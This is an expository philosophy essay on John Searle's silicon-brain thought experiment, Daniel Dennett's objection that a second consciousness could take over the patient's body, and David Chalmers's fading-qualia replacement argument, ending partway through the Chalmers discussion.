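# Searle's Silicon-Brain Thought Experiment and the Possibility of a Second Consciousness

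## What did Searle ask his readers to imagine, and why?

In his silicon-brain thought experiment, from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the American philosopher John Searle asks readers to imagine surgeons replacing a person's failing brain, piece by piece, with silicon chips. He describes three ways the operation might turn out for the patient and uses them to argue that consciousness is distinct from behaviour. A body could go on talking and acting normally without any experience, and a person could be fully conscious without being able to move. Most of the later argument concerns the outcome in which the patient's experience shrinks to nothing while the body keeps behaving as before.

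Searle calls his position biological naturalism. He holds that brain processes cause conscious states and that these states are themselves features of the brain, as much a part of biology as digestion. He wrote the book against theories that, in his opinion, left the mind out of the study of the mind. Behaviourists identify mental states with behaviour or dispositions to behave. Functionalists hold that a mental state consists entirely in its causal relations to other mental states and to the system's inputs and outputs, so on their view even a contraption of beer cans would have beliefs and desires if its parts stood in the right relations. Searle presents the silicon brain in the third chapter, where he attacks the idea that the mental has some important internal connection to behaviour.

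### Three outcomes of one operation

Searle asks you to imagine that your brain is deteriorating and you are slowly going blind. As a last resort, doctors implant silicon chips in your visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, and your vision returns to normal. But your brain keeps deteriorating and the doctors keep adding chips, until your skull contains nothing else and you can hear them rattle when you shake your head.

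In the first variation, your thoughts, experiences and memories continue as before. The chips duplicate your brain's input-output functions, and they also duplicate the mental phenomena that normally lie behind those functions. An input-output function fixes which outputs a system gives for which inputs. If someone holds up a tomato and asks what colour it is, the voice answers "red", but two systems could share this input-output pattern while using quite different internal processes. Searle uses the term "causal powers" for what goes beyond the pattern, meaning what a physical system can bring about. A brain has the power to move a tongue, but the power that matters most to Searle is the power to cause consciousness. The chips in the first variation have both powers, and the mental states they cause connect stimulus to response as they do in an ordinary person.

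In the second variation, your conscious experience shrinks as the implants accumulate, but your observable behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice, out of your control, reply, "I see a red object in front of me." Observers think you are fine while, from the inside, you are gradually dying, and eventually your experience shrinks to nothing. The term "original subject" will refer to the person whose brain the surgeons are replacing and from whose point of view Searle tells the story.

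Here the chips duplicate only certain input-output functions of the brain and not its power to produce conscious states. Searle offers a mechanism for readers who wonder how this could happen. He writes that, as far as anyone knows, the basis of consciousness lies in specific regions of the brain, perhaps the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem that helps to keep the brain awake. He supposes that these regions decay until they no longer support consciousness, while the chips reproduce the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system. The example fits the story only loosely, because severe damage to the reticular formation tends to eliminate consciousness entirely, as in coma, whereas Searle's patient goes blind first and can still hear the doctors, understand them and want to protest. But Searle needs only the general idea that consciousness and speech might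 depend on different parts of the brain.

In the third variation, your mental life stays intact, but you gradually lose the ability to act on your thoughts and intentions, until you cannot move at all. The doctors conclude that the chips are maintaining heartbeat and breathing in a brain-dead patient, and they propose to unplug the system. You hear every word but cannot object. Searle does not spell out what the chips duplicate in this case, but the description implies that they and whatever remains of the brain sustain consciousness and the vital functions, while the chips send no commands to the muscles. He adds that the silicon is not needed, since cutting the motor nerves would have the same effect. This also happens to real patients with severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. They can lose all movement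 while remaining fully conscious. For the second variation, Searle cites no such patients and relies on what the reader can imagine.

### Consciousness without behaviour, and behaviour without consciousness

From these cases Searle draws what he calls the principle of the independence of consciousness and behaviour. In the second variation the behaviour continues and the consciousness disappears, so behaviour is not sufficient for consciousness. The paralysed patient has consciousness and no behaviour, so behaviour is not necessary for it either. Searle then puts the principle to work on three propositions:

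1. Brains cause consciousness.
2. Consciousness has "some sort of conceptual or logical connection" with the way a body outwardly behaves.
3. The brain's capacity to cause consciousness is conceptually distinct from its capacity to cause movement, so that a system could have consciousness without behaviour, or behaviour without consciousness.

Searle thinks most of the philosophers he is criticising would accept both that brains cause consciousness and that consciousness is conceptually connected with behaviour. He takes the first claim as given. But he thinks the thought experiments establish a third claim, that the brain's capacity to cause consciousness is distinct from its capacity to cause movement, and nobody can consistently hold all three. He therefore rejects the conceptual connection with behaviour.

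The main conflict is between the second and third propositions. Both sides accept that brains cause consciousness, but this does little to decide whether consciousness is conceptually linked to behaviour. A great deal therefore depends on whether a reader can imagine the silicon cases without contradiction. Behaviourists can answer the paralysis case by saying that the patient still has the disposition to shout at the doctors, and would do so if the nerves worked. They have no such answer to a patient who keeps every disposition to speak and act but experiences nothing, so the second variation is the main argument against them. The phrase "some sort of" connection is very loose, however. Someone could hold that pain is by definition the kind of state that usually makes people wince, and one exceptional patient would not refute that view.

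The second variation, as Searle describes it, does not establish his full conclusion that behaviour, functional role and causal relations are all irrelevant to the existence of conscious states. He stipulates that the chips match the input-output functions of the central nervous system as a whole, but not that the parts inside interact as the neurons did. Functionalism, on Searle's own definition, also concerns the relations among internal states. A functionalist could therefore agree that a patient had lost consciousness if the chips produced the right outputs through a different internal process. To challenge that functionalist, the chips would have to make the new brain a functional isomorph of the old one, which is a system whose parts interact in the same causal pattern but are made of different material. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) bases a replacement argument on that stricter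 condition in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*.

Searle's claim is about ontology, meaning what exists and what its existence consists in. A conscious state could exist with all its essential properties even if it never led to any behaviour. He still thinks behaviour matters, because people learn about one another's minds partly from behaviour, and consciousness normally helps cause what a person does in response to what happens to them. From an evolutionary point of view, he says, the conscious mind functions to control behaviour.

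He supports this with a second story, about robots on a production line. Engineers know enough about the electrochemistry of human consciousness to build robots with a low level of it, and these robots make finer discriminations than unconscious machines and do better work. But the robots are miserable, so the engineers design a successor with the same input-output functions, using hardware that they know will not cause consciousness, and let the unhappy robots retire. Searle finds nothing incoherent in this research project. The story bears only on whether behaviour is sufficient for consciousness, and it assumes that engineers could know which hardware causes consciousness. A functionalist would ask how they knew. The story's advantage over the silicon-brain one is that nobody has to imagine losing their own consciousness from the inside.

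Searle wants readers to imagine the silicon brain that way because of a thesis he calls the first-person ontology of the mental. According to this thesis, every mental state must belong to a subject and exists only as that subject experiences it. He therefore tells readers to keep asking "What would it be like for me?" An outside observer sees the same healthy, talkative patient whether the chips have preserved experience or abolished it, and may conclude that the paralysed patient is brain-dead, though that patient has no doubt about being conscious. Searle thinks this would hold even if there were no third-person test, meaning a test that any competent observer could carry out using behaviour or physical measurement. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1993) calls the thesis "subjective ontology" in his *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, and criticises it in his objection to the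 second variation.

### Did Searle think any of this could happen?

A case is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and empirically possible if the laws of nature allow it. A dropped stone that floats up to the ceiling is logically possible but empirically impossible. Searle treats the first variation, in which silicon preserves the patient's whole mental life, the same way. He calls it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon alone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons. But he also says that this is an empirical claim, which nobody could establish by reflection alone, so the case remains logically possible. That is enough for his argument against people who assert a conceptual connection between mind and behaviour.

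Searle's use of "empirical" can be misread because, as he points out later in the same chapter, philosophers use the word in two senses. It can describe facts that happen to hold in the world, as opposed to facts of logic or mathematics, or it can describe facts that any competent observer can test. He thinks it is plainly false that all facts of the first kind can be tested by any competent observer. When he calls conscious silicon empirically absurd, he is making a claim about how the world happens to be, which is separate from whether anyone could check it.

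A case can also be logically possible but ruled out by the laws of nature. Chalmers observes that many people find it logically possible for an exact physical replica of a conscious being to lack consciousness, yet believe that every such replica in the actual world would be conscious. Similarly, describing a world without relativity does not falsify Einstein's theory. So if the second variation is coherent, it refutes the view that normal behaviour guarantees consciousness by definition. Someone could accept that result and still hold that, under the actual laws of nature, anything that behaves like a normal person in every respect is conscious.

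Searle had sounded much less doubtful about silicon in 1990 than he did in 1992. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, an article for *Scientific American*, Searle (1990) allows that a thinking machine made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes might be possible. It might turn out to be impossible, he adds, but "we certainly do not know that yet". In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied that his arguments show that only systems of neurons can be conscious. In his view, an artefact would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and a computer program could not supply them by itself. All of these statements leave the question to science, but Searle gives no evidence for the stronger 1992 wording at the point where he uses it.

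Some readers have treated the thought experiment as a prediction. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, says Searle maintained that experience would gradually vanish during the replacement, but in the book this is one of three imagined outcomes. The mistake is understandable, because someone who thinks that silicon cannot do what neurons do, and who supposes for the sake of argument that the patient behaves normally to the end, will naturally expect the experience to vanish.

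### Earlier versions of the story

Searle calls the thought experiment "something of an old chestnut" and says that he does not know who used it first, but that he had been using it in lectures for years. He also refers to his earlier use of it in *The Chinese room revisited* (Searle, 1982), a reply to critics in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*.

The silicon-brain story arose from a dispute over whether running a program could produce understanding. In 1980 Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for handling Chinese characters. The rules let the person give sensible written answers to questions in Chinese. The person understands none of it, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. One reply was that a program might simulate the brain of a Chinese speaker, nerve firing by nerve firing. Searle answered that such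 a program would copy the formal pattern of the firings but miss the causal properties that enable a brain to produce mental states.

In a commentary published with Searle's 1980 paper, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described what he took to be the consequence of Searle's view. In the passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes, integrated circuits replace more and more of your brain cells, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. Pylyshyn wrote that you would in all likelihood go on speaking just as you do now, except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Your words would become, for you, "just certain noises that circuits caused you to make".

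Pylyshyn meant this to embarrass Searle, whose view he found astonishing. Twelve years later Searle presented a very similar situation as a coherent possibility and drew a lesson from it. But Pylyshyn's circuits match the brain unit by unit, which comes much closer to a functional isomorph than anything Searle stipulates. Pylyshyn also writes about the loss of meaning, and his speaker apparently still hears the noises. His passage stops at about the point where Searle's patient is halfway through the operation, listening to a voice the patient no longer controls. Searle continues the case until no experience is left.

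Other philosophers worked on the same idea in the years between. Chalmers lists Steven Savitt among those who proposed replacement scenarios, and Savitt's commentary, "Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator", came out in 1982 in the same issue as Searle's reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a 1984 discussion by Cole and Foelber. In Cuda's "Against Neural Chauvinism" (1985), surgeons remove the neurons of a man called Fred in a series of operations, and a homunculus, a tiny person, takes over the role of each one. Cuda is arguing against Searle, whom he reads as requiring a conscious organism to be made of the proper material, most obviously neurons. At least in his letter, though, Searle allowed any material that had the power to cause what brains cause.

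In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) presents the story as something to look forward to. A patient lies awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models that layer and runs it on a nearby computer. The surgeon and patient compare the program's signals with those of the living tissue and adjust the program until the two match almost perfectly. Once the patient is satisfied, the simulation takes over and the surgeon removes the layer. The process is repeated layer by layer until the skull is empty. The old body then dies, and the simulation wakes up in a new one.

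Moravec's patient never loses consciousness, or even a train of thought, and in that respect the story resembles Searle's first variation. But Moravec only asserts this outcome. The only check he describes during the operation is comparing signals, and a perfect match would show that the program had the right input-output function, which the chips in Searle's second variation also have.

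## What are the two readings, and does Dennett's objection succeed?

Dennett quoted the silicon-brain passage at length in his 1993 *Journal of Philosophy* review of Searle's book because he thought it central to Searle's argument. His objection concerns the second variation, in which the patient's experience shrinks to nothing while the body goes on talking. Searle says that the chips reproduced certain input-output functions of the brain, but that the conscious mental life behind them "was left out". Dennett replies that the story could equally well end with a second consciousness taking over the body as the patient dies.

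The story has two readings, and the doctors would observe the same behaviour on either. On the no-consciousness reading, nobody is conscious once the original subject has gone, and the voice that answers the doctors is only a noise the machinery makes. On the new-consciousness reading, the chips support a different conscious subject, who now produces the body's speech and actions. This new subject answers to the patient's name and has the patient's memories and skills, but Dennett takes it to be somebody else.

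### The objection step by step

Dennett makes the objection in little more than a paragraph. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. During the second variation, the original subject hears the body speak, and the speech is not the original subject's own.
2. It does not follow that the speech is nobody's.
3. In the first variation, Searle accepts that a conscious silicon brain is logically possible.
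4. It is therefore also logically possible that the chips in the second variation support a new consciousness, and that the speech belongs to it.
5. Nothing in the original subject's experience rules this out, so Searle cannot conclude from the story that the chips failed to cause consciousness.

Dennett calls Searle's conclusion a non sequitur. He thinks readers miss this because Searle has told them to consider the case only from the first-person point of view.

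Searle himself claims that the speech is not the original subject's own. The patient wants to cry out about going blind, but the voice calmly reports a red object. The words contradict both what the patient believes and is trying to say.

The inference from "not mine" to "nobody's" is invalid. If you pick up a telephone and hear a voice, you know that you are not the one speaking, but you can't conclude from this that nobody is, or that somebody is, since the voice might be a recording.

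Dennett favours his own side when he calls the sounds "speech acts", the philosophers' term for things people do by speaking, such as asserting or promising. Searle, who wrote a theory of speech acts before he turned to the mind, holds that language gets its meaning from the mental states of its users. If the body performs speech acts, someone must be performing them, and the no-consciousness reading is false from the start. Dennett writes that the speech acts are "also not nobody's", which begs the question if he means it as a flat assertion. But he goes on to claim only that a new consciousness is logically possible, and adds that maybe the chips duplicated the power to produce consciousness and maybe they did not. His objection does not require a stronger claim than this.

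### Does one silicon mind make room for two?

Dennett says that his newcomer is just a reminder of Searle's first variation, where silicon supports consciousness. This is too quick, because the first variation only ever has one subject, whose thoughts and memories continue undisturbed as chips replace neurons. On the new-consciousness reading, the original subject is still alive and listening for part of the operation, so two conscious subjects share a skull. Searle never said that this was possible, and Dennett can't show that it is just by combining two things that Searle did allow. Two things can each be possible without being possible together, as when a coin can land heads or tails but not both on the same toss.

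Still, it is hard to find a contradiction in conscious silicon and a conscious remainder of a brain sharing one head. Suppose the first variation has already happened to one patient, whose brain is now conscious silicon. Surgeons could move that brain into another patient's skull and connect it to the mouth and limbs, leaving beside it some living tissue that can still hear and think. There would then be two minds in one head. Searle allows conscious silicon in the first variation and a conscious remainder of a brain in the second. Ruling out the combination would require a principle that one head can hold only one subject, and Searle offers no such principle.

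The new consciousness would also coexist with the patient's for only part of the operation. Searle draws his lesson from the end, when the patient has no experience left. By then the new-consciousness reading requires just one mind in the skull, supported by silicon, as at the end of the first variation, except that this mind is not the patient's. Whether anyone could have all the patient's memories and still be a different person is a separate puzzle about identity. It hardly matters whose consciousness it is when the question is whether behaviour can continue without any consciousness.

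Searle might answer that silicon cannot do what neurons do, and that the newcomer is therefore as absurd as the conscious chips of the first variation. But he calls those chips absurd only as a matter of empirical fact, and he insists that the thought experiment concerns logical possibility. He cannot rule out the newcomer on empirical grounds and then claim that the thought experiment showed its absence. He also later grants, in *'Consciousness and the Philosophers'* (Chalmers and Searle, 1997), that people might in principle build a conscious machine from nonbiological parts. If engineers can make an artificial heart that pumps blood, he asks, why not an artificial brain that causes consciousness? Chalmers observes in the same exchange that "brains cause consciousness" does not imply that only brains do. Searle's basic claim about brains is therefore compatible with a conscious newcomer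 in the chips.

### What did Searle stipulate?

Searle has a better defence than Dennett's review suggests. Dennett's quotation from the second variation stops where the patient is gradually dying from the inside. In the next sentence, Searle writes that the patient is "eventually mentally dead" and has no conscious mental life. He then reminds readers of his stipulation that the patient is becoming unconscious while behaving the same, and explains how this could happen. The brain regions that support consciousness decay until there is "no consciousness in the system". Meanwhile, the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system, though no consciousness is left "in the remnants of the system".

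If Searle stipulated that nothing in the patient's head is conscious, then "left out" restates a condition of the case. It isn't an inference, so it can't be a non sequitur. Searle's summary of the three variations partly supports this reading, because he introduces each one with the words "we imagined". The sentence that Dennett italicises, about the chips failing to duplicate the brain's causal powers, lacks those words but comes directly after them.

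This defence depends on whether the stipulation covers the chips. Searle sometimes describes only "you", as mentally dead or becoming unconscious, and a newcomer would not make those descriptions false. The word "remnants" is less clear, but it normally refers to what survives after most of something has gone, which in a decaying brain would be the living tissue. Searle also contrasts the chips, which do the input-output work, with the remnants, which have no consciousness left in them. The word "left" best suits the original subject's consciousness, since that is the one that has been fading. Read this way, the sentence about the remnants leaves open whether a newcomer is conscious in the chips.

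The phrase "in the system" suggests that the stipulation covers the chips too, because when the doctors in the third variation propose to unplug "the system", they must mean something that includes the chips. It is also hard to take "remnants" to mean tissue, since Searle's operation ends with the chips replacing the entire brain, which leaves no tissue for the stipulation to describe. He most likely meant that nothing in the skull is conscious, whatever it is made of.

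A later description of the case supports this interpretation. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind*, Searle (1997) refers readers back to the silicon-brain pages and imagines the finished machine announcing that it fell in love at first sight or finds a line of poetry thrilling. He writes that the "system" has no conscious feeling whatever, no more than a tape recorder has. This description rules out a second consciousness, although Searle wrote it four years after Dennett's review.

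However, the mechanism in the 1992 text does not justify such a strong stipulation. The decay of certain brain regions explains why the original subject's consciousness has gone, but the chips take over the input-output functions of those regions too. Searle says that the chips have no consciousness of their own, but he gives no reason why they could not support one.

### Can a stipulation settle the matter?

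Whoever devises a thought experiment may stipulate what happens in it, up to a point. If Searle says that the patient is going blind, no reader can object that the patient might see well. He can likewise stipulate that nobody in the story is conscious at the end, in which case Dennett's complaint that Searle has misdescribed his own case fails.

But a stipulation cannot make a description coherent. Someone can stipulate that a man is both married and a bachelor, but no such man is possible. Searle's opponents think his case has a similar flaw. A behaviourist will say that a body with all the normal dispositions and no mind is a contradiction. To answer the behaviourist, Searle needs a reason to think the case he has stipulated is possible.

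Searle does offer evidence. He asks readers to imagine what the operation would be like for them, and says they will then see that it is "perfectly conceivable" for their behaviour to stay the same while their conscious thought shrinks to zero. This is persuasive up to a point, because most people can imagine losing their sight, then their hearing, and then their thoughts, while a voice they do not control goes on chatting to the doctors. But they have imagined only that they themselves are no longer conscious, and Searle needs to show that nobody else is conscious in their place.

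A little notation makes the difference exact. Let $B$ mean that the body goes on behaving normally, and let $C(x)$ mean that $x$ is a conscious subject whom the body's brain or chips support. Let $s$ be the original subject, and let $\Diamond$ mean "it is logically possible that". The first-person exercise supports

$$\Diamond\,(B \land \neg C(s)),$$

which means that the body could behave normally without the original subject's being conscious. Searle's conclusion is

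$$\Diamond\,(B \land \neg \exists x\, C(x)),$$

which means that the body could behave normally without anyone's being conscious. Anyone who accepts Searle's conclusion must accept the weaker claim as well, but the reverse does not hold.

Repeating the exercise from the newcomer's point of view would not help. Suppose you found that the newcomer could fade too, with no change in behaviour, and that the same was true of every other possible subject. This would show that the body does not need any particular subject, but not that it can do without a subject altogether. Similarly, any given ticket in a raffle could lose even if one ticket must win.

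Searle's own account of consciousness explains this limit of the exercise. According to his first-person ontology, a newcomer's experiences would exist only from the newcomer's point of view, so a patient who asks "What would it be like for me?" could never find them.

The weaker claim does not trouble most of the philosophers Searle is attacking. A behaviourist who thinks that normal behaviour guarantees a mind can accept that this mind may not be the original subject's. On the new-consciousness reading, the original subject halfway through the operation resembles the paralysed patient in the third variation, who is conscious but cannot speak or move at will. The main difference is that somebody else is using the body. Searle introduced the second variation to show behaviour without consciousness, but on this reading it is another case of consciousness without control over behaviour.

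### Is one possible case enough for Searle?

To show that behaviour does not guarantee consciousness by definition, Searle needs only one coherent case of the behaviour without consciousness. It doesn't matter whether the story could also have gone another way. The same is true of zombie arguments in general, including the one in *The zombie attack on the computational conception of mind* (Bringsjord, 1999). A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experience. A single possible zombie is enough to refute a theory on which the right behaviour or the right program guarantees consciousness by definition.

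Dennett may even have conceded that case to Searle. He describes the no-consciousness reading as "only one of the logically possible interpretations" of the second variation, and if that reading is logically possible, so is behaviour without consciousness. Searle's principle would then be true, though he would have illustrated it carelessly.

Dennett probably did not mean to concede this much. His phrase "by Searle's own lights" suggests that he is arguing from Searle's assumptions without sharing them. Early in the review he accepts seven propositions that Searle attributes to modern materialism, revising only the one that plays down the importance of consciousness. Another is that intelligent behaviour, together with causal relations to it, is in some way the essence of the mental. Someone who believes that has little reason to grant that a body could go on behaving intelligently without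 a mind.

The force of Dennett's objection depends on what the reader already thinks. Readers who already find zombies conceivable can accept Searle's stipulation, and Dennett has given them no reason to change their minds about behaviour. Undecided readers were relying on the first-person exercise to show that such a case is possible, and Dennett is right that it does not show this. He is wrong to treat Searle's summary as a simple mistake in logic, since Searle was repeating what he had already stipulated. The weakness in Searle's argument is that it supports a stipulation about the whole system with an exercise that concerns only one subject.

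### Do the unconscious robots close the gap?

Searle introduced his story about miserable production-line robots to "buttress" the silicon-brain case, and in one respect it is the better example. Engineers replace conscious robots with unconscious ones that do the same work. No human patient is listening from inside the new robots, so nobody is tempted to reason from "I am not doing this" to "nobody is doing this". Searle describes the replacements from outside as totally unconscious, which rules out any new consciousness in them. If that description is coherent, he has a case of behaviour without any consciousness and doesn't need the second variation.

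But he assumes that the new robots are unconscious. The point in dispute is whether any hardware could keep the old input-output functions without causing consciousness. A behaviourist would say that none could, because anything that behaves as the conscious robots did is conscious too.

Searle appeals to the reader's judgement that the project makes sense, and does not claim to prove that it is possible. His appeal carries some weight with a reader who has no theory to defend, but people can understand a project that nobody could complete. For example, we can understand a request for a flat triangle with three equal sides and three unequal angles, because having equal sides and having equal angles are different ideas, but no such triangle is possible. Two concepts can therefore be distinct even though nothing could fall under one without the other. Searle's third proposition is that the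 brain's capacity to cause consciousness is conceptually distinct from its capacity to cause movement, and he goes straight from this distinction to the claim that a system could have either capacity alone.

In *Conversations with Zombies*, the philosopher Todd Moody quotes Searle's conclusion about the robots as a comment on whether the distinction between conscious and unconscious robots makes sense. The new-consciousness reading does not threaten that distinction. Dennett's objection assumes that the chips either support a conscious subject or do not, and that Searle means something different by each. The disagreement is about whether two systems that behave identically could differ in this way, and the robot example does not help resolve it.

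Searle's setup also seems inconsistent. He first says that the conscious robots can make discriminations that unconscious robots could not make, then asks the engineers for an unconscious robot that makes the same discriminations. Taken strictly, his first statement means that the engineers must fail. He presumably meant that the unconscious robots available at the time could not make them, and with that qualification the story is consistent. But the slip matters because Dennett found a similar tension elsewhere in the book and based a second argument on it.

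### Does flexible behaviour favour a newcomer?

Dennett bases the second argument on Searle's fourth chapter, where Searle asks why evolution produced consciousness. Searle answers that it gives organisms much greater powers of discrimination and more flexibility and creativity. He illustrates this with patients whom the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described. During certain epileptic seizures, they became totally unconscious but carried on with what they were doing. One kept playing the piano, another walked home through busy streets, and a third kept driving, though he might discover afterwards that he had gone through red lights. Searle observes that all these activities were routine, and he thinks normal conscious behaviour has a flexibility that the patients' behaviour lacked.

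Dennett applies this to the silicon brain. The patient's body behaves as flexibly and creatively as before, and Searle says that consciousness provides these benefits. The original subject should therefore infer that a silicon consciousness is probably providing them. Dennett concludes that, on Searle's own theory, the evidence favours the new-consciousness reading. He adds that the passages on evolution flatly contradict Searle's earlier insistence that consciousness is independent of behaviour.

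Searle's claim that consciousness gives an evolutionary advantage does not contradict his independence principle. He presents the advantage as a fact of biology, and he had already said in the third chapter that consciousness normally helps to control behaviour. The independence principle concerns what is conceivable. A person can hold that legs evolved because they help animals to get about, and also that a machine could get about on wheels. Similarly, Searle can hold that evolution gave us flexible behaviour by making us conscious, and that some other mechanism could produce equally flexible behaviour without consciousness.

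Even so, the second argument counts against Searle. If loss of consciousness shows up in human behaviour as rigidity and missed red lights, then a body without these signs is some evidence that somebody is conscious. Searle could answer that Penfield's patients had human brains and that silicon might work differently. That reply is fair, but it only makes the evidence uncertain and gives no positive reason to prefer the no-consciousness reading.

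Dennett's argument that the odds favour a second consciousness also fits badly with his claim, earlier in the review, that neither science nor the original subject's point of view can shed any light on whether one exists. The two claims are compatible only if he is borrowing a different part of Searle's book each time. The earlier claim would rely on the idea that consciousness exists only for its own subject, and the later one on the idea that consciousness improves behaviour. Dennett would probably say that this is his point, since he thinks the two ideas do not belong together.

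### Did Searle ever answer?

Searle does not appear to have published a reply to this objection. Dennett wrote in the review that he could not see how Searle had overlooked such an obvious gap or, if Searle already had a refutation, why he had kept it from his readers.

Searle had a good opportunity to address the second consciousness in December 1995, when The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Dennett together with Searle's reply, but the reply did not mention it. Dennett's letter directed readers to the 1993 review for a detailed account of the difficulties in Searle's position, but did not restate the point about a second consciousness. Searle promised to take up every substantive point in the letter and answered under six numbered headings. He defended the Chinese room at some length and denied that he had ignored his critics. He also complained that Dennett kept referring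 to devastating arguments that were always made elsewhere, in some earlier review or book. Searle then chose one of those earlier pieces to answer, a 1987 attack on the Chinese room.

In a footnote to the same reply, Searle listed where he had responded to objections, including the journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, where he had answered commentators on his 1992 book. His contributions there include *The connection principle and the ontology of the unconscious* (1994), a reply to Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore, and *Consciousness, the brain and the connection principle* (1995). The connection principle is Searle's thesis that every unconscious mental state must in principle be able to become conscious. Dennett had attacked that thesis too, in the same review, but it is separate from the silicon-brain thought experiment. Searle also said in 1995 that he had not answered every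 objection because some had not seemed worth answering. He may have thought that his stipulation already dealt with Dennett's objection about the silicon brain.

Searle came closest to returning to the matter in his 1997 review of Chalmers. There he restated the silicon-brain case and used another unconscious robot against Chalmers's claim that the right functional organisation always brings consciousness. He asked readers to imagine a robot that behaves as if it were conscious, and to suppose that brain processes cause consciousness and that the robot has nothing like a brain structure sufficient to cause it. Given those suppositions, the robot is certainly unconscious, but they are premises about causes, and Searle does not derive them from imagining anything. In the same passage he accused Chalmers of begging the question. Chalmers could have made the same charge against Searle, because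 someone who believes that functional organisation is enough for consciousness will not grant that the robot lacks a sufficient cause.

The restated silicon case also contains the original gap. In Searle's first example, the chips might send signals that make us get up and cross the room, while "we might not be conscious we are doing so". That claim is only about us, so a second consciousness could be experiencing the walk. Two sentences later, he describes a machine with no conscious feeling whatever. His only support is that such a system involves no contradiction, which a behaviourist or a functionalist would deny.

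## Could the original subject notice the fading?

Searle's second variation requires the original subject to notice the fading. Halfway through the operation, the subject is amazed, wants to cry out about going blind, and hears a voice say something else. The no-consciousness and new-consciousness readings differ on who or what produces that voice, but both include a horrified subject who hears it. Chalmers argues that if chips take over the brain's work neuron by neuron, there can be no such subject, because nothing in the patient's head could correspond to the horror. Whether his argument applies to Searle's patient depends on how the surgeons connect the chips, and Searle says little about that.

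### From Chalmers to Robot

The argument concerns functional isomorphs. To specify the causal pattern that they share, Chalmers says, one must state how many components the system has, how many states each component can be in, and how everything depends on everything else. Write $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the states of the components, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the output. The pattern then consists of rules of the form

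$$s_i(t+1) = f_i\big(s_1(t), \dots, s_n(t), x(t)\big), \qquad y(t+1) = g\big(s_1(t), \dots, s_n(t)\big).$$

Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share all these rules and their components are in corresponding states at the time. Without the condition about states, Chalmers's sleeping twin might count as his isomorph, even though the twin does not share his experiences. The description must also be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably sufficient for a brain.

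Chalmers wants to show that any functional isomorph of a conscious being has the same kind of experiences as that being, a claim he calls the principle of organizational invariance. He begins by supposing the opposite, that a silicon isomorph of himself, called Robot, has no experience at all. He then describes a series of cases leading from himself to Robot in very small steps.

In the first case, a chip replaces one neuron. Transducers turn the electrical signals and chemical ions that reach the chip into a digital signal, then turn its output back into electrical and chemical signals. The neighbouring neurons receive exactly what the old neuron would have sent them. In the next case, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and exchange digital signals directly. The groups of chips grow until biochemistry remains only at their edges, and finally no neurons are left. If glial cells, the brain's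 other main type of cell, also matter to the processing, chips replace them too. Every system in the series is an isomorph of Chalmers, so each one says and does what he would.

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with shouting fans, the smell of junk food, a throbbing headache and players in bright red and yellow. Robot behaves the same way at the same game but, by hypothesis, experiences nothing. Chalmers asks what the systems between him and Robot would experience.

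### Fading or sudden disappearance

If Robot has no experience, experience must either weaken gradually along the series or stop abruptly somewhere. Chalmers finds the abrupt stop very hard to believe. Replacing a single neuron would end a vivid experience of a basketball game, and switching back and forth between that neuron and its chip would make a whole field of experience blink on and off. Any cut-off, whether at 50 or 25 percent of neurons remaining, would be arbitrary. If the neuron itself were replaced in stages, the replacement of a few molecules could end the experience. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with a jump like this. Some physical systems change greatly after a tiny disturbance, but they pass through the values in between, so he counts them as models of fading.

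Chalmers calls the gradual alternative "fading qualia", where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience. Halfway along the series is a system he calls Joe. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees a faded pink. Joe hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, feels the headache as a mild twinge, and no longer experiences many of the differences between shades of red. Yet he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may even complain about the noise. If a judgement is a state with a certain functional role, he also judges that his experience is vivid. Joe is conscious and rational, but he is wrong about everything he is experiencing.

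Chalmers thinks that such an error about one's own experience is less believable in Joe than in Robot, since in Robot there is nobody to be wrong. When experience fades in ordinary life, functioning changes with it. People falling asleep, for example, don't go on believing that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Patients with blindness denial insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their ability to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe reasons as well as Chalmers does. He also rejects the charge that he is using a slippery-slope argument, like the argument that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. He accepts that there could be a continuum between consciousness and its absence, but objects to the middle of this one because Joe would be wrong about his own experience.

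He concludes that experience does not fade, so Robot was conscious after all. He presents this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. The argument concerns what the laws of nature allow, and he grants that fading qualia may be logically possible.

### No room for an amazed subject

Searle's patient seems to avoid Joe's problem. Joe does not notice that his experience has faded, whereas Searle's patient notices the blindness and has true beliefs about it but cannot act on them. Chalmers quotes the passage about the red object and replies that the system has no room for those beliefs.

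He assumes that a belief must make some difference to how a system works, either in its behaviour or in some internal process. Only a very strong dualist, who thinks the mind can change independently of the body, would deny this. Searle's patient has acquired the belief "I can't see anything", a desire to cry out and a feeling of amazement. These are all new, so something physical must correspond to them.

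The patient's surviving neurons cannot supply an awareness of the fading. They receive the same signals and fire in the same way as before the operation. That firing once helped support ordinary thoughts, such as "Nice basketball game", and nothing about it has changed that could turn such a thought into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!"

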